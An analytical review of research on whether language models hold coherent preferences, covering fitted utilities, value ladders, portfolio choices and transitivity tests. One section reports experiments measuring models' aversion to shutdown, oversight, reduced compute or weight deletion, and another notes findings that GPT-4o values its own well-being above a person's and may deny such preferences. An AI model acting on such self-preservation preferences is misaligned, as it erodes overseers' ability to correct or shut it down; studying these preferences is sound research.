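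The correlations with MMLU may be confounded because MMLU also tests whether a model can pick the right letter. A weak model that has trouble connecting letters to options would do badly on the exam and give noisy answers about outcomes. In addition, Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, which developers had already trained to act as assistants, so the study cannot separate the effects of that training from those of general capability.

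### What a cycle rate measures

To test for transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often a model's choices among them formed a cycle. They report that the rate fell below 1% for the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%. The rate could fall because a ranking is taking shape, or because models are following the same ranking more reliably.

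Suppose a model ranks x above y and y above z, and each of its three pairwise choices follows that ranking with probability p, independently of the others. Only two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. The model can choose x over y, y over z and z over x, with probability p²(1 − p), or make the opposite three choices, with probability p(1 − p)². The probability of a cycle is the sum of these, which simplifies to p(1 − p).

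| Probability that each choice follows the ranking | Share of triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

The ranking is the same in the last three rows, so cycles can fall from 24% to 1% without any change in what the model tends to prefer. A small model with many cycles may already have a ranking that its noisy answers hide.

Accuracy on held-out pairs has the same weakness. If a model follows its ranking 60% of the time, the majority of its 20 answers will match the ranking for only about 81% of pairs, counting ties as half right. Even utilities that captured the ranking perfectly would score no higher. Less noise in the answers may therefore partly explain both the rise in accuracy with MMLU scores and the greater similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found between the utilities of more capable models.

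Decisiveness alone would not produce a low cycle rate, however. A model that chose arbitrarily within each pair but always repeated its choice would still have cycles in a quarter of triples. GPT-4o's rate is also lower than noise spread evenly across pairs would produce, since p(1 − p) is about 9% when p is 0.903. This would be expected if GPT-4o's answers vary mainly between outcomes of similar utility, because a mistake between two such outcomes rarely creates a cycle with a third. Small differences in the reported rates deserve little weight, though, because the coin-flip baseline is 33% rather than the 25% that independent coin flips should give, and the paper does not explain why.

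Neither measure shows how detailed a ranking is. A hypothetical model could sort the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, with disasters at the bottom and great public benefits at the top. It would always choose the outcome in the higher tier and would choose arbitrarily for each pair within a tier. Two random outcomes would share a tier about one time in six, and the fitted utilities would get about half of those pairs wrong, so their accuracy would be about 92%, the same as for GPT-4o. Cycles could occur only when all three outcomes shared a tier, so their rate would be about 0.7%, lower than GPT-4o's.

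A score of 92% is compatible with a ranking that only sorts the 500 outcomes into six tiers, so it is not evidence of a precise ordering. GPT-4o's preferences may well be finer than six tiers, though. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports an accuracy for single topics that a ranking could not reach by only separating one topic from another.

### Gambles, effort and delay

The tests with gambles are more demanding. The Thurstonian model estimates how far apart two outcomes are in utility from how consistently the language model chooses one over the other, and gambles give a second way to estimate that distance. If the two estimates agree, the utilities capture the distances between outcomes as well as their order.

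Mazeika and colleagues added gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the outcomes and fitted utilities for them in the same way as for the others. An agent that maximises expected utility should value a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The average distance between the fitted utility and this weighted average fell sharply as models' MMLU scores rose.

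Utility Engineering found a weaker trend for uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not state. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. A model has to combine its preferences with its beliefs about the world to do this, so the result is some of the best evidence in the study that the utilities are more than a list of likes and dislikes. However, a model that rated each description by its overall tone could produce part of the effect, because it would also place a gamble between its best and worst results. Distinguishing this from real weighting by probability would require a gamble with uneven odds, such as nine to one.

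The researchers also tested whether models value some states because of what they lead to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or does not, and then either wins it or burns out and leaves. He wins it 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he does not. If a model values effort as a means, its utility for each starting state should be the average of its utilities for the two end states, weighted by how likely each is to follow from that starting state.

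More capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and the trend with capability disappeared. They take this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end. But a model that rated hard work and promotion highly just because both sound good would produce the same result, since realistic scenarios tend to pair appealing actions with appealing consequences.

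When choosing between money now and money later, more capable models came closer to a pattern that economists usually regard as inconsistent. Utility Engineering offered each model $1,000 immediately or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and worked out how quickly the model discounted the future. Models with higher MMLU scores made choices that fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely, which also tends to describe people's choices. Their choices did not fit an exponential curve any better.

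Under hyperbolic discounting, a preference can reverse just because time passes. Suppose a model divides a sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, because it values the later payment at about $938. If both payments are delayed by another year, it values them at about $455 and $536 and prefers the $1,500. Once that year has passed, it would prefer the $1,000 instead. Mazeika and colleagues always offered one payment immediately, so they did not observe such reversals directly, but their fitted curves imply them. A model's choices can therefore have no cycles at any one time and still conflict with its choices at another time.

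### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility. They checked how well these predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices between pairs of outcomes. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the best probe did little better than chance. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the best probe's accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. Within a model, probes generally did better in later layers.

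The probe worked from one outcome at a time, so its success means the information needed to predict a choice is present before the model compares outcomes. The researchers report no intervention, like those on Othello boards, to test whether the model uses that information.

Utility Engineering also reports no comparison with a baseline such as word vectors, so the probes may be detecting little more than pleasant and unpleasant wording. The poor result for the smallest model doesn't rule this out, because noisy choices are hard to predict from any set of features.

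### When the order of the options decides

Some models choose the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. In pairs where they had no strong preference, GPT-4o tended to answer A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. If a model answers A all 20 times, each outcome wins ten times, so the average over the two orders is an even split. Critics objected that this averaging makes a habit of picking one letter look like indifference, and makes the models seem more coherent than they are.

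Mazeika and colleagues reply that the habit expresses indifference, just as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever option was labeled A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

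This reply shows that the model's preferences affect its answers despite the habit, but not that the model is indifferent when the habit determines its answer. If the first option always got a small bonus, the bonus would decide close choices and leave the others unchanged, which would produce the same pattern with the car. Averaging would also improve the fit in this case, because it cancels the bonus.

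One way to distinguish the two explanations is to improve an option slightly. A model that is truly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,100 to the car. If a model still answered A in both orders when offered $3,100, it would count as indifferent between the car and each sum while preferring the larger sum to the smaller, which no utility function allows. It would have either a weak preference hidden by its habit of answering A or no settled preference between cars and money of roughly that value, which would be a gap in completeness.

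GPT-4o's average confidence over all pairs was 90.3%. An even split counts as 50% confidence, so even splits can make up at most about a fifth of the pairs. Position habits therefore cannot account for its orderly choices as a whole. They matter more for weaker models, and when a model sees the options in only one order.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern how models value different people. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and the lives of roughly ten Christians for that of one atheist. They also report that the model values its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and note that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

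GPT-4o did not state any of these ratios. The researchers asked it to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people, fitted a utility to each outcome, and then fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

Here N is the number of people, a measures how much utility rises with N, and b sets the overall level for the group. The exchange rate comes from the numbers of people at which two groups' curves have equal utility. If both curves have the same a, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a).

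Dividing by a makes the exchange rate very sensitive to how much a model's preferences depend on the number of people. If the gap between two groups' levels is 0.46, the exchange rate is about 3 to 1 when a is 0.4, 10 to 1 when a is 0.2, and 100 to 1 when a is 0.1. A slight preference between groups can therefore look like an extreme bias if the model barely distinguishes saving ten people from saving a hundred.

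Mazeika and colleagues defend the curves by showing that the curves fit GPT-4o's utilities very closely, and they left out any group or individual whose curve fitted badly. This answers the concern that the curves distort the utilities. Critics also objected to using a fitted curve to make claims about what GPT-4o is willing to trade. Such claims sound like predictions about how the model would advise a hospital or allocate a relief budget, and the researchers didn't test predictions of that sort.

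Another difficulty is that the question asks which of two observations implies a better state of the world, and news of a rescue also implies that someone was in danger. That danger may be more surprising in some countries than in others, so a preference between two such reports could reflect the model's beliefs about the countries as well as how much it values their people.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their prompts specify no shared starting point, so a model that already believes cancer has been cured might assign little utility to the news that it has. They saw little sign of distortion in practice, but two models with the same values could still have different fitted utilities if their beliefs differ.

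Money is a natural common unit for testing whether such trade-offs are consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility function based on money can fit a model's answers to several types of question at once. As its title indicates, the answers are not consistent.

### Choosing on paper and acting

A forced choice has no consequences, so critics also questioned whether the results justify describing models as utility maximisers. Mazeika and colleagues point to a test with open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They separately fitted the model's utilities for the possible answers, then checked how often its free-form answer had the highest utility. The largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the 8-billion-parameter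 Llama 3.1.

This shows that the preferences aren't limited to single-letter answers. A model choosing at random from a list of ten paintings would match its top-ranked option only 10% of the time. But no painting was in danger, and the question read like a hypothetical. A model might also name the most famous painting in both tests because it comes to mind first. The result shows a form of coherence, in that models often express the same preference when asked in two different ways. Whether that preference would affect how a model carries out a task is a separate question, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' stated preferences and their behavior on tasks.

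### One ranking or several

The underdetermination thesis depends on whether a model's ranking stays the same when something else changes. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for superficial changes to the prompt. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes.

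*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of the categories stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the order within categories varied substantially. The median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, which would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1 or 25 to 1.

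That is roughly what one would expect if the fitted utilities fell into a few stable tiers but the detail within each tier was much less stable. It also makes the exchange rates the least secure findings in *Utility Engineering*, because they depend on the distances that change with context.

A model can also produce quite different rankings when a prompt tells it whom to imitate. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate the preferences of American politicians. The simulated utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Accurate imitations of Sanders and Trump should differ, but the result means that the ranking the researchers found without such instructions is one of several that the same network can produce. That ranking may belong to the assistant character that developers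 trained the model to play.

Utility Engineering provides no evidence on whether a model retrained from a new seed would develop the same preferences, because Mazeika and colleagues tested finished models and did not retrain any of them from scratch. They did show that further training on a set of target choices can change a small model's utilities, so its knowledge of the world, at least, did not fix its original ranking.

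## Value ladders and other stricter tests of consistency

A utility function that predicts a model's choices among 500 outcomes may stop predicting them when one outcome improves slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested for this. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. A model has a cycle in its preferences if it prefers A+ to A and A to B, but picks B over A+.

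### Building the ladders

Ajayi and colleagues started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. They dropped those with no clear better or worse direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus, and those that could vary only in quantity, such as sums of money. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each remaining outcome by varying a single property. One of the resulting seven-rung ladders varies how happy a person is for ten minutes, from a faint flicker of contentment on the first rung to the most intense joy of their life on the seventh. The original outcome, in which the person is simply happy, is the fourth rung.

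After human reviewers had picked out 35 ladders for revision, GPT-5.5 audited all 146. It preferred the higher rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons for 123 ladders, and put the seven shuffled rungs in exactly the intended order for 109. It also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders clearly passed this check and 22 clearly failed. Ajayi and colleagues treated the other 115 as inconclusive and did not exclude them for it. In total, 100 ladders passed the comparison and ordering tests and did not clearly fail the third check.

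Ajayi and colleagues then compared every rung with 30 fixed outcomes from other categories, asking each question 20 times, as Mazeika and colleagues had. For each ladder and fixed outcome, the results form a curve showing how often the model chose each rung over the fixed outcome. This gave 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if it never falls from one rung to the next. They illustrate this with two invented curves.

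| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open-weight model, failing a value-ladder test. The model chose between saving one alligator from death and a degree of human happiness that rose with each rung. It chose happiness less often on the fourth rung than on the third, and less often on the seventh than on the sixth.

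### Scores with and without reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues tested several models with and without written reasoning. The table gives the share of curves that passed and the share in which a statistical test showed that the model chose better rungs more often.

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Rising trend, reasoning off | Rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
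| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (full size) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
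| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. Nano, the smallest version, passed more often with reasoning than either larger version did without it. The full-size model did worse than Mini in both settings. Even with reasoning, it only matched Llama 3.1 and Ministral, which have 8 billion and 3 billion parameters and did not reason. Outside this family, reasoning made less difference, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by almost nine percentage points with reasoning.

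*Utility Engineering* reported that more capable models have more coherent preferences. The value ladders show no such trend, but they are weak evidence against it because only one model family was tested in several sizes. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that this imitation makes small models more coherent.

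The lowest score came from GLM-4.5 base, which was pre-trained but not trained as an assistant. The slides present this as strong support for the view that a base model mixes many characters and later training selects among them. But Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it gave to A and B, not from sampled answers. As a result, much smaller dips may have been enough to make its curves fail. Its choices followed the ladders more reliably than almost any other model's, with a rising trend in 87.4% of curves.

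The researchers also tested whether the ladders helped to predict choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. The formula used the height of the rung and which fixed outcome it was paired with to estimate the probability that the model would choose the rung. They measured how often this estimate was higher for an answer in which the model chose the rung than for one in which it chose the fixed outcome. Guessing would score 50%. The formula scored 91.8% on average, compared with 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the rungs. The difference was statistically significant for 95.1% of the combinations of model and ladder.

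The models therefore respond to improvements in an outcome, but not reliably at every step. We would expect this if the models ranked outcomes only coarsely, and a coarse ranking is also consistent with the 92% accuracy of GPT-4o's fitted utilities.

### How much a failed curve shows

Strict monotonicity is a severe test because a curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the curves rose or stayed level at about 92% of steps. Ajayi and colleagues accept that many failing curves mostly rise. The closest curve that never changes direction explained, on average, 93% of the variation in each curve. They still prefer the strict measure, arguing that a model whose preferences followed the ladder would never choose a better rung less often than a worse one.

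That is too strong if the answers contain any randomness. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so a better rung can be chosen less often than a worse one. Suppose one rung's average utility is 1 above the fixed outcome's, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1. The language model will choose that rung 84% of the time. If the next rung is 1.2 above but the standard deviation is 1.5, the language model will choose it only 79% of the time. The curve then fails the test even though the average utilities are in the right order.

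A dip creates a cycle only if the curve falls from above 50% to below it. A model that chooses one rung over the fixed outcome 90% of the time and the next rung 85% of the time still usually prefers both rungs to that outcome. Ajayi and colleagues describe a measure that counts only dips too large to be sampling noise, but their results tables don't include it. They report that win rates were mostly close to 0% or 100%, which suggests that many of the dips were large. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also finds inconsistencies that a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise cannot explain.

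Another possible explanation is that the models disagreed with the order of the rungs. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by asking each model to compare the rungs directly. On average, the models chose the higher one 97.3% of the time, and the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99.4% of the time. Even if all its mistakes involved neighbouring rungs, it would have been wrong about only 2% of those pairs. Yet 41.4% of its curves failed, which means that at least 7% of the steps between rungs had a dip. The model recognised the better rung when it saw both, but did not always value it more when it saw only one of them beside an unrelated outcome.

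Flat curves are a more serious problem for the scores. A model that always chooses saving a life over any degree of happiness produces a curve that stays at zero, which passes the test. That choice is coherent, but it is little evidence of whether the model can keep seven degrees of happiness in order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as "notably flat". With reasoning on, 42% of its curves had no detectable rise. Its choices were also the easiest to predict after the researchers shuffled the rungs, so the fixed outcome often affected its choices more than the rung did.

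Flatness may also explain part of the benefit of reasoning. When the GPT-5.4 models reasoned, the share of curves with a rising trend fell by 9 percentage points for Nano, 12 for Mini and 11 for the full-size model. If all of those curves went from failing to passing, they would account for less than a third of Nano's gain but more than half of Mini's and the full-size model's.

Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and was also one of the models tested, while the judge, GPT-5.5, came from the same developer as the GPT-5.4 models. Human reviewers checked the ladders, but few clearly passed the check on properties, so the rungs may differ in unintended ways. In the happiness ladder, for example, the fourth rung is much shorter and plainer than its neighbours, and the seventh adds laughter and tears. Such differences could cause a dip without any change in how much the model values happiness. Ajayi and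 colleagues acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring rungs apart, and propose a study comparing human and model judgements of them.

They also argue that noise would affect every subject equally, whereas scores varied widely between subjects. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But the 100 ladders include only one about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so the wording of a few ladders could produce these differences.

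### Choosing between investments

Preferences look much more orderly in a narrower setting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. They scored the models' single-letter answers against six conditions from economics, with 1 as a perfect score.

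| Condition | What it required | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters offered | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If the model prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio goes from worse than a reference to better, the model's preference crosses an even split | 1.000 |
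| Reflexivity | The model gives equal probability to two identical portfolios | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

Ten of the twelve models scored at least 0.96 for completeness, but this condition is much weaker than completeness in decision theory because forced choice hides any gaps in a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster state a range of 0.957 to 1.000 for transitivity, but their results table gives a score of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

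Transitivity is easier to achieve when each option consists of two numbers. A simple formula, the expected return minus a penalty for risk, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' preferences on the main set of choices. A model that always followed such a formula could not have cyclic preferences. But on randomly chosen pairs of portfolios, the formula explained only 48% to 71% of the variation.

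The models did badly on the other two conditions. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on identical portfolios, because they nearly always chose the portfolio in the same position. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But position also affected choices between different portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster swapped the order, the open-weight models stuck to the same position in 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and in 42% of choices between portfolios of nearly equal value. They never did so when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. For independence, six models scored about 0.5 or lower. A score of 0.5 means that an irrelevant third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three.

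The portfolio experiment also shows that preferences can be coherent without being determinate. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.994 for transitivity with the standard question and 1.000 when the same information appeared in a compact layout, but its estimated risk aversion was 60 times lower with the compact layout. This was an extreme case, and the estimate for Gemma 4 hardly changed. Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards different risk attitudes, one close to neutral and one more cautious. Both copies learned their targets accurately and scored at least 0.958 for transitivity, so training can give the same model either of two coherent preferences.

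### Trading points against shutdown or deletion

The least favourable results come from *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which tested eight models on trade-offs specific to AI systems. In its game, a model chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. Choosing 3 also carried a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, human oversight or reduced computing power, or a chance that someone would delete the model's weights. In another version, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the size of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

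The paper called a model's responses in a scenario coherent if its choices changed substantially with the stakes and never reversed direction. Five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario (10.4%) met this test, one with a gradual change and four with an abrupt switch. Another 17 showed a weaker or less regular response, and 26 showed no trade-off. The paper's introduction gives the coherent share as 8.3%, which matches the four abrupt switches alone.

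Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points only when there was no chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them until the chance reached 50%. Both models count as coherent, although they weigh deletion differently.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid these penalties only to keep earning points. If so, telling them that it was the final round should have removed the effect, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses hardly changed. GPT-5's estimated aversion to losing capabilities fell only from 0.20 to 0.16. It was no longer statistically significant, but that could be because the researchers collected ten answers per level instead of 50.

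### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treats the same pattern of choices.

| Pattern as the stakes rise | Value ladders | Portfolio continuity | AI-specific trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice never changes | Passes | Left out | No trade-off |
| A large change with one small reversal | Fails | Passes | Weak at best |
| An abrupt switch with no reversal | Passes | Passes | Coherent |

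A model that always makes the same choice gets a perfect score on a value ladder, but the trade-off study counts this against it. In 14 of the 26 combinations that showed no trade-off, the model's choices did not change as the stakes rose. The prompt told models that their goal was to maximise points, so a model that always chose 3 was following its instructions consistently. It may have been indifferent to shutdown or put the instructions first, and neither is incoherent. The 10.4% figure mostly shows how rarely models made a clean trade-off in this game.

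Small reversals matter in the ladders and the trade-off study, but not in the portfolio study's continuity test. That test requires only that the model favours the changing portfolio at one point along the path and the reference portfolio at another. In the trade-off study, GPT-4o's response to losing capabilities changed by 90 percentage points but counted as weak because the change was uneven. Near an even split, a percentage based on 50 answers has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance alone can easily make a gradual change look uneven. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

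The options in a value ladder are also harder to compare than portfolios. Portfolios differ in two stated quantities, so a model can compare them consistently by applying a simple rule. A value ladder may require the model to weigh happiness against an alligator's life, which have no obvious common measure. Ladders are therefore the better test of whether a model has a general ranking of outcomes, although flat curves should not be scored as successes.

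### Reasoning on other tests

Reasoning does not improve every kind of consistency. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, all four became more biased towards options in a particular position, and the bias switched direction in one of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, being the first option was worth about as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and about 14 with it.

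In an experiment on gambles, higher reasoning settings reduced inconsistency but did not eliminate it. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 28 pairs of gambles. In each pair, one gamble offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one. The models chose between the two gambles and, in separate sessions, set a selling price for each. The choice and the prices implied opposite rankings 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these conflicts, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern that psychologists found in people in the 1970s.

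Some conflict is unavoidable if a model usually chooses one gamble but usually prices the other higher. For example, if it chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices must conflict at least 45% of the time, however the answers are paired. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, this unavoidable part fell by only 7 percentage points, from 34.2% to 27.1%, while total inconsistency fell by almost 18. More than half of the improvement therefore came from less random answers rather than closer agreement between the models' choices and prices.

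## The same comparison test applied to facts and to moral choices

A consistency score for preferences is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the same model is on questions of fact. If it also contradicts itself about which of two cities is larger, its inconsistency may have little to do with values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) made this comparison in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models forced choices about two factual subjects and two matters of judgement, then analysed all the answers in the same way.

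### Cities, isotopes, jokes and pedestrians

Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The models chose which of two US cities has more people, which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life (the time it takes half of a sample to decay), which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. Each pedestrian had traits such as age, profession and sometimes whether they were crossing legally. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which the public made about 40 million decisions for imaginary self-driving cars.

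Chawla, Thompson and Young asked about each pair in four wordings and in both orders, several times each, and labelled the options with random letters.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Sampled answers vary, so the researchers needed a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two figures. If it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, it misses the requirement by 20 percentage points, although most of its answers still fit the ranking A, B, C.

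A random utility model can't produce such a result if it has one ranking and the noise on each item is drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring of two items depends only on the gap between their hidden scores, and never falls as the gap widens. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the model must choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C.

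Chawla, Thompson and Young measured the average shortfall from this condition over all sets of three items, then simulated how large it would be if the answers came from one noisy ranking. The real shortfall was significantly larger in every combination of model and task they list, even when they held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The simulation is approximate because it replaces each item's hidden score with its average win rate, a substitution the researchers justify only for scores that are fairly close together.

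By their figures, with wording and order fixed, the models' answers were less consistent than a single noisy ranking would make them, by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the Moral Machine, 4.1 for half-lives, 2.7 for jokes and 2.3 for city populations. (The half-life average covers six models, because the results include no figure for Qwen 3.6.) All seven models were less consistent about whom to sacrifice than about which city is larger. Five of the six models with half-life figures were also less consistent about whom to sacrifice than about half-lives, but often by a small margin.

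This is some evidence that models' rankings are more coherent for factual questions than for moral choices. But familiarity matters too, since models were also less consistent about half-lives than about city populations, though both are factual. The gap between the two factual tasks is nearly as large as the gap between half-lives and the Moral Machine.

### Why a violation need not mean several rankings

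People break strong stochastic transitivity even when they judge something as simple as area. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment with three rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which were equal in area. People picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time against the smaller one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. They picked each of the two equal rectangles half the time when comparing them, so strong stochastic transitivity requires the second figure to be at least 85% too. Rectangles of different shapes are harder to compare, which explains the result without assuming that people have two conflicting ideas of area.

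The same thing happens with preferences. In an example attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell makes the bicycle clearly better than the plain one, but the child still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as reliably as over the plain bicycle. The value ladders used comparisons of the same kind.

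Choices based on a single ranking can therefore break the condition if the noise differs between items or pairs, as it can in the Thurstonian model. He and Natenzon show that models of this type guarantee only a moderate version of the condition. In the earlier example, the moderate version requires A to beat C more than 70% of the time, the smaller of the two figures, instead of at least 80%.

GPT-OSS 20B's cycle is harder to explain as noise, because the Thurstonian model cannot produce cycles, however much the spread of the noise varies between items. Noise whose shape also varies between items can produce them. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of four dice with different numbers on their faces. Each die beats the next two times in three, and the fourth beats the first equally often. Each roll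 is the die's average score plus independent noise, and the shape of that noise differs from one die to the next. The tests on language models therefore rule out one ranking with identical noise on every item, but they do not rule out one ranking with other kinds of noise.

### Fitting several rankings at once

Chawla, Thompson and Young propose that a model has several rankings, each free of contradictions, and uses different ones for different answers. Voting theorists have known for centuries that combining consistent rankings can create cycles. If a third of voters rank three candidates A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

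To test the idea, they extended the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores. If items i and j have scores θᵢ and θⱼ, the probability of choosing i is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In the extended version, the language model first picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, to allow for cases in which it answers at random, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry scores for that ranking. The overall probability of choosing i over j is the average over rankings:

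P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θᵢₖ / (e^θᵢₖ + e^θⱼₖ)].

The fitting program could use up to five rankings and tended to leave unneeded ones with little weight. To summarise the result, the researchers calculated an effective number of rankings,

exp(−Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ).

The effective number of rankings equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. With weights of 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4. Fitting the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine gave three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, an effective number of about 2.6.

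The table lists the language models from smallest to largest. An asterisk marks a fit that the researchers flagged because the estimation had not converged properly.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Moral Machine | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 | 2.43 | 3.49* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 4.89 | 1.64* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 | 2.81* | 1.88 |
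| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 | 3.86 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 |
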